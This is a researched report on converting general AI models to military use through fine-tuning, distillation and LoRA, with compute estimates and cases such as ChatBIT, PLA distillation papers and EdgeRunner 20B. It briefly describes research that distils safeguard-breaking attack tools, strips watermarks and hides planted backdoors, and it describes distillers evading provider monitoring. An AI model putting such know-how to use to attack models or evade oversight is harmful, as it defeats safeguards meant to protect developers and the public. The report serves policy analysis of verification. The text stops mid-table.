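# Repurposing Commercial AI Models for Military and Strategic Use Through Cheap Fine-Tuning

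## How a general AI model is made, and when it is given a use

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of work, from translation to writing code, because it learned from a very large body of examples instead of following rules for one job. Companies build most of the leading models to sell. Armed forces and intelligence services want them too, but seldom need to build their own because they can adapt a commercial one, usually with a small fraction of the computing used to train it.

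The largest training runs tie up thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which gives outsiders some chance of noticing them. But some claim that a state monitoring a rival's military AI through those runs alone learns what the rival's models could do, not what the rival will use them for. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) makes the economic part of this argument, which is that a developer can put a model through its main training for civilian purposes and that converting it to military ones afterwards could be cheap. Whether the claim holds depends on when someone decides a model's use and what outsiders can see at that point.

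Apertus is a convenient example of a model's life cycle because its developers published the code, the data recipe and the intermediate versions along with the finished model. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It is a public research project and weaker than the leading commercial systems, but it went through the same stages.

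### Pre-training

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit in a network of simple calculations affects the next. The larger version of the Apertus model has 70 billion of them. Pre-training gives the weights useful values. The training software feeds the model text, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they did this over 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages.

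Developers measure the work of training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team's estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that does this arithmetic). The team estimates that repeating the run would take 4,096 GPUs about 90 days and use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

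The developers and whoever pays for the computers make only broad decisions during pretraining. The Apertus team, for example, made about 40 percent of the training text non-English, dropped pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and filtered out toxic material, none of which commits the model to a particular use.

Even if the Swiss had not announced their training run, an outsider might have noticed its power use, water use and heat, which Hickey lists as signs of a large run. The size of a run gives a rough idea of the model's ability, because total compute has been a fair indicator of what models can do. For this reason, some laws set a compute threshold above which developers must report. Size does not reveal purpose, however. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, observes that training a model for social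 benefit and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and "at most differ in the code and data they use". Shavit compares this to uranium centrifuges, which produce reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long they run and in what configuration. Monitoring AI is harder than monitoring uranium, because an inspector can measure how close a uranium sample is to weapons grade. No such measurement exists for a pre-trained language model, since the same trillions of tokens are useful for both translation and intelligence analysis.

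The point about hardware applies to running a model as well as training it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network for national security research. Venado uses Nvidia's GH200 chips, as does Alps, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus.

An inspector with the developer's cooperation could examine more than chips. Under Shavit's scheme, chips would save occasional snapshots of the weights, and developers would keep a transcript of each training run. From these, an inspector could establish the total compute, whether the training text included code for cyberattacks, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and how the trained model scored on agreed tests. Most of this information concerns the model's abilities. Shavit also says the scheme cannot detect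 the fine-tuning of existing models or the copying of weights.

### Post-training

A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that comes after, and it is the first stage at which anyone shapes how the model behaves towards users.

The Apertus team trained its model further in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on chosen examples of requests and good replies. The team used about 4.2 million examples, a third of them in several languages and others on mathematics, code, finance and the Swiss regional language Romansh. The second stage was alignment, which adjusts a model towards replies that score well. An existing scoring model rated replies to about 380,000 prompts on uncontroversial subjects. For another 73,000 prompts on contested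 subjects, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, on matters such as refusing harmful requests and leaving decisions to humans, and had a different AI model rate each reply against it from 1 to 9. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, those who took a side agreed with the articles 97 percent of the time.

The charter is a little over two pages long, and the procedure does not depend on its contents, so a defence ministry could write a different one. It would need the weights, a suitable set of prompts and some skilled staff, but would not need to repeat the 90 days of training on 4,096 chips.

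Post-training takes far less computing and data than pre-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours for pre-training another open model and 4,000 for post-training it, or €470,000 against €8,000 at an assumed price of €2 an hour. The ratio in FLOP is wider, roughly 150 to 1, because the chips ran at 21 percent of their peak speed in pre-training and well below 10 percent in post-training. Post-training is therefore an even smaller share of the total when a monitor counts operations instead of chip-hours. The proportions for data are similar. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens (23.7 terabytes) for the pre-training of Olmo 3, a fully open American model, and 45 billion (180 gigabytes) for its post-training.

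These are modest models, though, so the ratio may not hold at the leading laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, finds that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when a model is used. A company that spends heavily on these will leave more evidence of the work.

Fine-tuning a small model leaves little trace. Four thousand GPU-hours is 64 chips running for two and a half days, which an outsider would struggle to tell from any other job in a data centre. Hickey points out that fine-tuning data is better evidence about an actor than pre-training text, because pre-training text is vast and general. So the most telling evidence of purpose is in fine-tuning, the stage that is easiest to hide.

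### Release

Once a model is finished, its developer usually either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer decides which, unless a government overrules it, and carrying out that decision takes almost no resources compared with training.

How a developer provides a model affects who can see its later use. With paid access, every request passes through machines run by the developer or a contractor, so someone can in principle notice a military use and cut the customer off, though a rival state sees none of this. With open weights, anyone can examine the model, but neither the developer nor other outsiders can see how it is used. The Safety Report adds that nobody can recall the weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. A company may also use a model internally without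 releasing it, and the Safety Report singles this out as an area where outsiders know especially little.

The Swiss AI model Apertus has a licence that permits commercial use. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads in its first year. Its developers have published almost everything about how they made the model, but they do not know all the ways it is used. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m that "we cannot track its use completely", and could name only particular cases, including pilots at the Federal Supreme Court and in the city of Zurich.

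### Software and daily use

Running a finished model to get answers is called inference, and it happens inside other software. At the least, an operator adds a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of each conversation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who made Apertus, leave its purpose for others to choose. They recommend a system prompt for a general chatbot, expect operators to write others for other tasks, and warn that nobody should deploy the model without "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing".

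According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, a local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Apertus to translate confidential documents for the canton of Ticino. The company trained it on language data in several rounds, then on human translations and feedback. On the company's own benchmark, the model's score rose from 90 to 94 percent, compared with 92 percent for the untuned 70-billion-weight version. The canton runs the tool on chips in its own data centre, initially for about 100 employees. Artificialy's translation tool had previously run on Mixtral, a French model, which the company replaced with Apertus.

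A second case is even closer to military use. CSCS (2026) describes how Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, built a search and analysis tool on Apertus. Journalists use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, trace politicians' positions over time and find where their later actions contradict their earlier statements, work that would otherwise take days. With intercepted messages in place of the transcripts and foreign officials in place of the politicians, this would be intelligence work. An intelligence service would want better accuracy, more languages and tighter security, which could be expensive. The large training run in Lugano would look the same in either case, and the newsroom's use is public only because the editors were willing to talk about it.

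### Capability and purpose

A model's capability is what it can do, and anyone with access can test for it. Its purpose is what a person sets it to do, which can change without any change to the weights. Hickey writes that "whether a system is civilian or military depends on who the user is." The difficulty this creates for other states is called distinguishability.

The purposes that worry rival governments are mostly ordinary capabilities in particular hands:

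- **Intelligence analysis** means sorting and comparing more reports and intercepts than analysts can read.
- **Targeting support** means finding and tracking things to strike. Hickey's example is a model with a general ability to recognise objects, which an army fine-tunes on satellite and sensor data until it can pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles.
- **Cyber operations** draw on the ability to find flaws in software, which serves the defender who repairs them and the attacker who breaks in. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, makes this point about Apertus itself, and the Safety Report mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.
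- **Weapons research** uses the same scientific reasoning that companies sell to universities.
- **Automated AI research**, in which AI agents write code and run experiments to build better models, is strategic because a lead there would feed into all the others. It is also what a commercial laboratory would do anyway.

A model's capabilities limit what it can be used for. The first Apertus handled only text, so it could not read satellite photographs, whereas version 1.5, released in July 2026, accepts images and audio. Hickey notes that a model able to predict a missile's path still cannot stop the missile without an interceptor. Tracking capabilities is therefore a useful way to learn which uses are possible, even though there are many. People who design verification technology already treat checking how a model is actually used as a separate task. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees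 for AI Compute* (2025) treats verifying that safeguards against military use are in place as part of deployment, after training is over.

### Who converts a model, and by what route

The developer of a general model can adapt it for military use itself. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI would help the US Department of Defense develop AI workflows for national security missions.

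The developer's government can also take the lead by buying access and running the model on its own networks, as at Los Alamos. The company may keep some say over how the model is used. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company will review nuclear security uses selectively, and researchers with security clearances will advise on safety. In practice, the roles of customer and developer overlap. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", a change in behaviour that a customer might request and a developer carry out. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue for the records, and counting chips would not have revealed the request.

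Converting a commercial model to government use can also be slow. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT only after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work.

The remaining possibility is that a third party with the weights gives the model its use. Such a party needs little from the original developer, as Artificialy's work for Ticino shows. A foreign army could download the same files and would have less reason to announce what it did with them.

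There are three ways to adapt a finished general model to a particular use. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a relatively small, chosen set of examples, such as labelled satellite images. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Scaffolding gives the model tools, documents, memory and a sequence of steps to follow, and uses no training compute.

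## Obtaining a model to convert: open weights, paid access and distillation

All of these methods start from a trained model. A military body that does not train its own can buy one from a domestic company, download one with public weights, or query a stronger model over the internet and train a smaller one on the answers. These routes differ most in who could later prove they were used.

### Buying from a domestic company

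The Pentagon's agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are examples of paid access. A purchase produces a contract, security approvals and invoices, and a company that hosts the model also has logs of how the customer uses it. The buyer and seller hold these records, but outsiders know about the American agreements from announcements, press reports and a lawsuit, so a rival's intelligence service can start with public information.

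China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), discloses less, though it posts some tenders online. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders from that year named DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and one named Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had by then shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on an AI system powered by DeepSeek.

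A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, and a vehicle on display shows what a manufacturer wants to sell. They do not establish whether soldiers use the product or whether it works, but they are better evidence of purpose than anything an observer could get from the data centre where DeepSeek trained the model.

### Downloading open weights

When someone downloads a model, the hosting site logs the download, usually with an internet address, a time and perhaps an account name. This entry is of little use for identifying a user who went through an intermediary. Anyone who has the files can also pass them on without leaving an entry in the host's logs.

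The best-known military case is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had described the model in a paper that June. They built it by fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They designed it to answer military questions and hoped it would help process intelligence and support operational decisions. They claimed that it outperformed models roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the model had been put into service.

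A Meta executive dismissed ChatBIT's dataset of 100,000 examples as tiny beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But those trillions are for pre-training, which Meta had already done. The dataset is also small for post-training, since the Apertus team used about forty times as many examples for the supervised part alone. Given the small dataset and the lack of any account of the tests, ChatBIT is better evidence that PLA researchers tried this approach than that they got a good model.

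Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use, warfare and espionage, and the company said that the PLA's use was unauthorised. It could do little else because the researchers already had the files. A few days later, Meta announced an exception that let American defence and security agencies and their contractors use Llama. The public learned of ChatBIT because the researchers published a paper about it. The licence itself gave Meta no way to detect such use.

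Licences matter even less now that Chinese companies publish strong models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows use for any purpose. A PLA contractor can download R1 without breaking any terms and without DeepSeek knowing.

### Distillation, step by step

Some of the strongest models are available only through paid access. A user who wants a local model with some of their ability can use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". For example, in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, Su and McMillan (2023) at the University of Notre Dame aimed to produce a small model that could describe a piece of computer code in a sentence, a task OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did well.

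1. **Questions.** They took 2.15 million short pieces of code from public projects in the programming language Java and put the same request for a one-sentence description in front of each.
2. **Answers.** They sent these to GPT-3.5 during June 2023, collected the descriptions and threw out about 20,000 that were empty or not in English.
3. **Training.** They took a model of only 350 million weights, already pre-trained on Java code, and fine-tuned it to produce GPT-3.5's description when given the code. This took 10.5 hours on one workstation GPU.
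4. **Checking.** Fifteen programmers compared descriptions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred GPT-3.5's 52 percent of the time and the student's 46 percent, and their ratings for accuracy, completeness and concision did not differ significantly.

After this, the teacher is no longer used. The student runs on a single 16-gigabyte GPU, and the code it describes stays on site.

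For harder skills, developers also collect the teacher's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, so that the student learns how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. Li, Pu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought*, working at Xidian University with a counter-terrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. They had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, write eight different responses to each question, then corrected the weaker ones by hand before fine-tuning a smaller model on the results.

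Distillation can use a modest number of examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers had a cheaper model translate them, then used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a 72-billion-weight Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is getting repeated use from one expensive query.

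According to Su and McMillan, a small student model can match a large teacher on one speciality, but small models trained to imitate everything tend to fail on requests unlike their training examples. This weakens the argument by Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) in *Mind the Gap* that the debate over publishing weights is futile, partly because an adversary with only paid access can replicate a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. They are right about narrow tasks, which include many military ones, but copying a leading model's general ability takes far more queries and a student that is already strong.

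### Why distillation suits classified networks

Armed forces keep their most sensitive work on networks with no internet connection, so an analyst there cannot send a document to a company's servers. A small distilled model can run inside such a network. Only the training questions have to go to the teacher model, and they can be drawn from public material similar to the secret material the student model will handle later.

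American institutions see the same advantage. NSPDI's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, describes using 1,500 papers to teach two versions of Llama to summarise scientific papers the way Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 does. The researchers recommend the method to agencies that are not allowed to share data with outside AI services. They estimate that having Claude summarise 100,000 papers would cost roughly $2,000. At that rate, its summaries of 1,500 papers would cost about $30.

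### What the model's owner can see

The company that runs the teacher model has a record of the distillation, with the account, the payment, the internet address and the full text of every question and answer. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude from Chinese laboratories across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

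Customers can obscure this record. According to a joint advisory by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), Chinese companies engaged in distillation buy access through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", use intermediaries that strip out information about the user, and spread their requests over several providers so that no provider sees them all. The agencies advise American companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also suggest that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers and share records with each other.

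All of these signs depend on volume, which is a poor indicator of purpose. The Notre Dame team sent GPT-3.5 about twenty times as many queries as were sent in the attack Google cited, but for an academic project on software documentation. The Shanghai team kept only about 5,000 answers. A military laboratory building a narrow tool from a few thousand public documents would look to the provider like any small customer, and it could ask its questions without mentioning a weapon. The provider's own government might get the logs with the company's help, but a rival government would not.

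### What Chinese military researchers have published

Most of what outsiders know about military distillation in China comes from a July 2026 review of published papers. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, analysed more than 60 papers for *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026). The institute shared the research with Reuters, which checked the literature and found about two dozen more cases with military links, for a total of more than 80 papers and patents (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Both accounts conclude that PLA-linked researchers widely use distillation, with American models among the teachers, to make small specialised models that they can run themselves. Cheung adds that they want the teacher models' reasoning for use in surveillance, cyber warfare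 and tactical decisions.

One of the main cases is PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Baptista describes it as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because its number begins with 96. Baptista reports that the unit's researchers used GPT-3.5 to summarize sensitive military source code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model meant to run entirely within military networks.

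The abstract of *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not mention military code. It describes training an open-source model of 350 million weights on GPT-3.5's output, because tools such as ChatGPT require programmers to send their code to an untrusted third party, which many organisations cannot accept. It also follows Su and McMillan's abstract almost sentence by sentence, with the same teacher, the same size of student and the same concern about third parties. Cheung quotes the paper's finding of no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision, which Su and McMillan's team at Notre Dame had also reported two years earlier.

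The most likely explanation is that a PLA unit repeated a published American method. If it used the same kind of data, it sent OpenAI ordinary public code, and only the finished student model would have processed sensitive code. Sending military code to OpenAI would have defeated the stated purpose. On this reading, the case is less dramatic than Reuters' account, but more useful for judging how hard such conversions are to detect, since OpenAI would have had no reason to notice it.

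The other prominent case comes from the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry. Researchers there used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to generate artificial training examples for a program that sorts texts into categories. According to Cheung, they propose using the program to monitor social media and moderate content. These proposed uses are closer to police work and censorship than to combat.

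One of the remaining papers, by researchers at the Army Engineering University, surveys ways to distil knowledge of how to break a model's safeguards into small, fast attack tools. A group from the Air Force Engineering University, the PLA Information Engineering University and an undisclosed unit distilled several models into a stand-in that they could practise attacking. A project on securing military data funded their work. Another paper, by researchers at PLA institutions, concerns removing watermarks, the hidden statistical marks that can show whose outputs a model was trained on. Engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group shrank models to run on the processors inside street cameras, where they pick out faces in crowds in poor light. Cheung notes that most of the public security work uses Chinese teacher models, not American ones.

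Some of Cheung's evidence supports his argument only weakly. He cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an explicit attempt to conceal a model's origins, but its title and his own endnote indicate that it is about hiding a planted flaw in a model that many parties train together. He also says that a China Electronics Technology Group institute has built tools for intelligence collection and for tracing cyberattacks, but the work he cites is a survey of other people's research.

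The papers show that people in Chinese military institutions understand distillation, have used American models as teachers and have particular uses in mind, but not that any unit has fielded a system made this way. Cheung writes that distilled models are "either already being used, or are proposed to be used", but the example closest to use is the street cameras, which are for policing. He responds to doubts about how much the papers reveal by arguing that Chinese journals run one to two years behind the work, so the published experiments, on models from 2023 and 2024, show the least that these institutions can do. This is a fair point about the age of the models, but a publishing delay is not evidence that the prototypes have been fielded.

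It is also hard to identify the starting model in PLA work that does not depend on distillation. *Design and Implementation of Scenario Generation Based on Large Language Model* (Hu, Dong et al., 2025), from an armoured forces academy and several other army bodies, uses a language model to write scenarios for combat simulations. The title and affiliations indicate the task and the likely users, but not which developer's model the work started from.

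### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, the American agencies publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies call distillation itself legitimate and useful, but object to the scale of its use, the evasion of access rules and the targeting of restricted abilities.

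They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. This discrepancy does not clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to want to see the underlying logs, which the American companies hold.

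China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The foreign ministry also dismissed the claims, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Moonshot had already denied in July building its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

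The Chinese side is right that distillation is common. Developers everywhere use large models to train cheaper ones, and the University of Virginia project did so for the benefit of American agencies. The American companies can point to their terms of service. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's restrict using its output to train systems without permission. OpenAI also requires its approval for national security and intelligence uses. Cheung cites a legal scholar at Xiangtan University who considers the clauses against distillation practically unenforceable, because copyright protects expression and distillation copies a model's capabilities.

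People also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. AsiaOne quotes an American official as saying the US government considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had made it. These answers may be a sign of distillation, but the models could also have picked them up from the large amount of text on the web written by American chatbots.

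Distillation matters for military conversion because its products can be released as open weights. A commercial company can distil an American model and publish the weights of its own, which a military contractor then downloads. The American developer's logs could reveal the company's queries but not the contractor's later use, so the last identifiable user would be a civilian firm. CNAS argues that the effects of distillation on American security are already visible in the adoption of models from DeepSeek and others by China's security services. It has good evidence that Chinese security bodies use DeepSeek's models, but it is much harder to show how much of those models' usefulness came from American models' answers.

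## Fine-tuning on military data: the steps, the compute and a tested case

Once a military body has a model's weights, the most direct way to convert the model to military use is to train it further on military material. The Research and Analysis Center (TRAC), a US Army body, turned to this after a large army experiment in October 2022. It had used a small open model to summarise documents on a classified network, and the model did poorly on text full of army jargon and descriptions of equipment. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes the three generations of TRACLM, the model the centre built in response, each meant to correct a failing of the one before. These models are old and small by current standards, but later projects follow much the same steps.

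### Turning manuals into questions and answers

The team used simple scripts to download more than 4,300 unclassified documents, over 80 million tokens in all, from the army's public website. For the first TRACLM, they barely cleaned the text and trained a model with 3 billion weights to predict the next token in it, as in pre-training but on a much narrower set of texts. The model correctly answered 31 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions from army courses.

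Training a model only on manuals makes it better at continuing manuals, but soldiers want to ask it questions. For the second version, the team started from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, removed tables of contents and reference lists from the training text, and added supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 general questions with example answers. The score rose to 58 percent, but the model handled follow-up questions badly. Ruiz and Sell suspected the cause was too few examples and the lack of any about the army.

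For the third version, the team had a larger open model, Mixtral, rewrite the manuals as about 500,000 questions and answers. Mixtral wrote and graded a pair for each passage, retrying up to ten times, and the team discarded passages that never yielded a good enough pair. They added 300,000 general examples and trained Mistral 7B on the combined data, and the model reached 70 percent.

Part of this improvement came from better starting models. The fairest comparison is with Mistral's own chat version, built on the same base, which scored 61 percent. Llama 3, a general model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in April 2024, scored 73 percent without army training, more than the army's specialised model scored on the questions most like a real army exam.

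Newer projects use the same method with more checks. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American start-up EdgeRunner AI split the work among several models. One summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers from each section with the summary as context, and another sorted the pairs into those to keep, repair or discard. In *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, the writing model also consulted related passages before it answered. One example question is about the six steps of the dynamic targeting process, which the answer lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fine-tuning on such answers is also distillation, because they reflect the habits of the model that wrote them as well as the content of the manuals.

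### Adjusting the weights without losing skills

During supervised fine-tuning, the software feeds the model a question and its reference answer and checks what probability the model gave to each token of that answer. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average of −log(probability) over those tokens, so it is high when the model gave the reference answer a low probability. The software then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and updates each weight:

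new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Training software refines this rule, but the principle is the same. The software repeats the update for each batch of examples, and one full pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. The weights that encode army terminology also encode grammar, arithmetic and the model's other abilities, so a high learning rate damages its general skills. FitzGerald and colleagues got their best results with a learning rate of one millionth or lower. In one set of trial runs, they raised it tenfold from one millionth and kept the other settings the same. Errors on infantry questions rose from 1.35 to 6.15 times those of their final model. Small batches also disturbed the model's reasoning.

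A team can check for this damage by running the same public tests before and after training, and limit it by mixing general examples in with the military ones, a practice called replay. Park and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in three steps: raw documents, then questions and answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, which shift the model towards the better kind. In the main supervised stage, they mixed 939,000 general examples with 255,000 military ones.

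On the five general tests that both the starting and final models took, the average fell from 64.0 to 63.0 after training on the raw documents and to 61.1 after supervised fine-tuning on the questions and answers, then recovered to 63.4 after training on the pairs. The final model's reported average is higher, at 64.7, because it includes a test of instruction-following that the starting model did not take.

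### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so it needs a lot of chip memory and produces a complete new copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both. A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it:

new weights = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a typical size in a model of about 70 billion weights, it holds 67,108,864 numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many as W. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the software can add it to W. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

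The addition can change every number in W, but only in combinations of 16 patterns. That is usually enough to teach a style or a narrow task, but it is less suited to adding a large body of facts. If a team attached such a pair to four matrices of this size in each of 80 layers, it would train about 84 million numbers, roughly a tenth of a percent of the model. These would fit in a file of less than 200 megabytes, so a headquarters could keep one general model and send each unit a small file for its own work. EdgeRunner AI already offers something like this. According to a sales brief published by Intel, the company can quickly build custom add-ons, called adapters, for particular customers.

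A later variant, QLoRA, also stores the frozen weights at lower precision. A 70-billion-weight model takes up about 280 gigabytes at full precision, but Ruiz and Sell note that QLoRA lets researchers fine-tune one on consumer graphics cards with little loss of quality. They expected that hardware requirements might become negligible, which would let any part of the Department of Defense make its own models.

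### Estimating the compute

The rule of thumb that gave 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training the 70-billion-weight Apertus on 15 trillion tokens also works for fine-tuning:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the model multiplies every weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Computing the gradient takes about four more, for a total of about six.

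Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 15,000 times less than pre-training took, and far below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Eight of them running at a third of that speed would finish the fine-tuning in about 44 hours, while the pre-training would take them about 76 years. At the €2 per chip-hour that EngGPT2's developers assumed, the fine-tuning would cost about €700.

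The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The model uses every weight for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them, which lowers the count for pre-training and fine-tuning alike.
- The billion tokens include repeats, so a set of 100 million tokens read ten times would cost the same.
- The team trains all the weights. LoRA skips the gradients for the frozen ones and saves up to a third of the arithmetic.
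- The chips reach a third of their peak speed. EngGPT2's post-training stayed well below a tenth, and at a tenth the job would take six days.
- The chips have enough memory. Full fine-tuning of a model this size barely fits on eight H100s at best, so a team would probably use LoRA, or more chips for less time.
- The first run works, and someone has already prepared the data.

The number of weights and the factor of six cancel out, so the ratio of 15,000 is 15 trillion pre-training tokens divided by 1 billion fine-tuning tokens. A developer who put a model through full post-training on 100 billion tokens would get a ratio of only 150. Conversion therefore takes thousands of times less compute than pre-training only if the fine-tuning is narrow, not if the project rebuilds the model's behaviour completely.

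Park and colleagues provide a check on the formula. Their first stage trained a model of 8 billion weights on roughly 117 million tokens, which comes to 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and took about four hours of chip time on Nvidia's newer B200. That is about a sixth of the chip's peak speed, so the formula's assumption of a third is somewhat generous. All their training took about 166 chip-hours, or a few days on two or three chips.

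FitzGerald and colleagues do not report how much compute they used, but a rough estimate is possible. Their starting model has about 21 billion weights and uses only about 3.6 billion of them for each token. If their 1.6 million records were about as long as those of Park and colleagues, ten passes through them would take around 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They made more than 40 full training runs, most with a single pass, which would bring the total to a few times 10²⁰ FLOP. The whole project, including failed experiments, would then have used about as much compute as the worked example above.

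### EdgeRunner 20B against GPT-5

FitzGerald and colleagues make the strongest published claim about what this kind of training can achieve. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on question-and-answer records made from military documents and websites. They wanted a model that would run on a soldier's own machine when the network was down or the data was too sensitive to send. The original model generates 262 tokens a second on a high-end graphics card, faster than GPT-5 over the internet, and 23 on a MacBook Air.

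They built four test sets. The combat arms set has 180 questions, mainly on infantry, and the combat medic set has 446. The cyber operations set has 142, which a former army cyber expert wrote from scratch. The largest, mil-bench-5k, has 5,000 questions on general military matters. They used AI to help write all but the cyber questions, and three army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience vetted the AI-assisted questions.

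They tested their model, EdgeRunner 20B, against GPT-5, then among the strongest models available, with both at low, medium and high reasoning levels. The table shows how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner 20B made than GPT-5 at the same level, calculated from the team's published relative error rates. A win or loss is a difference the team found statistically significant.

| Test set | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
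|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (180 questions) | 5% fewer, tie | 27% fewer, tie | 35% fewer, win |
| Combat medic (446) | 8% fewer, tie | 32% more, tie | 69% more, loss |
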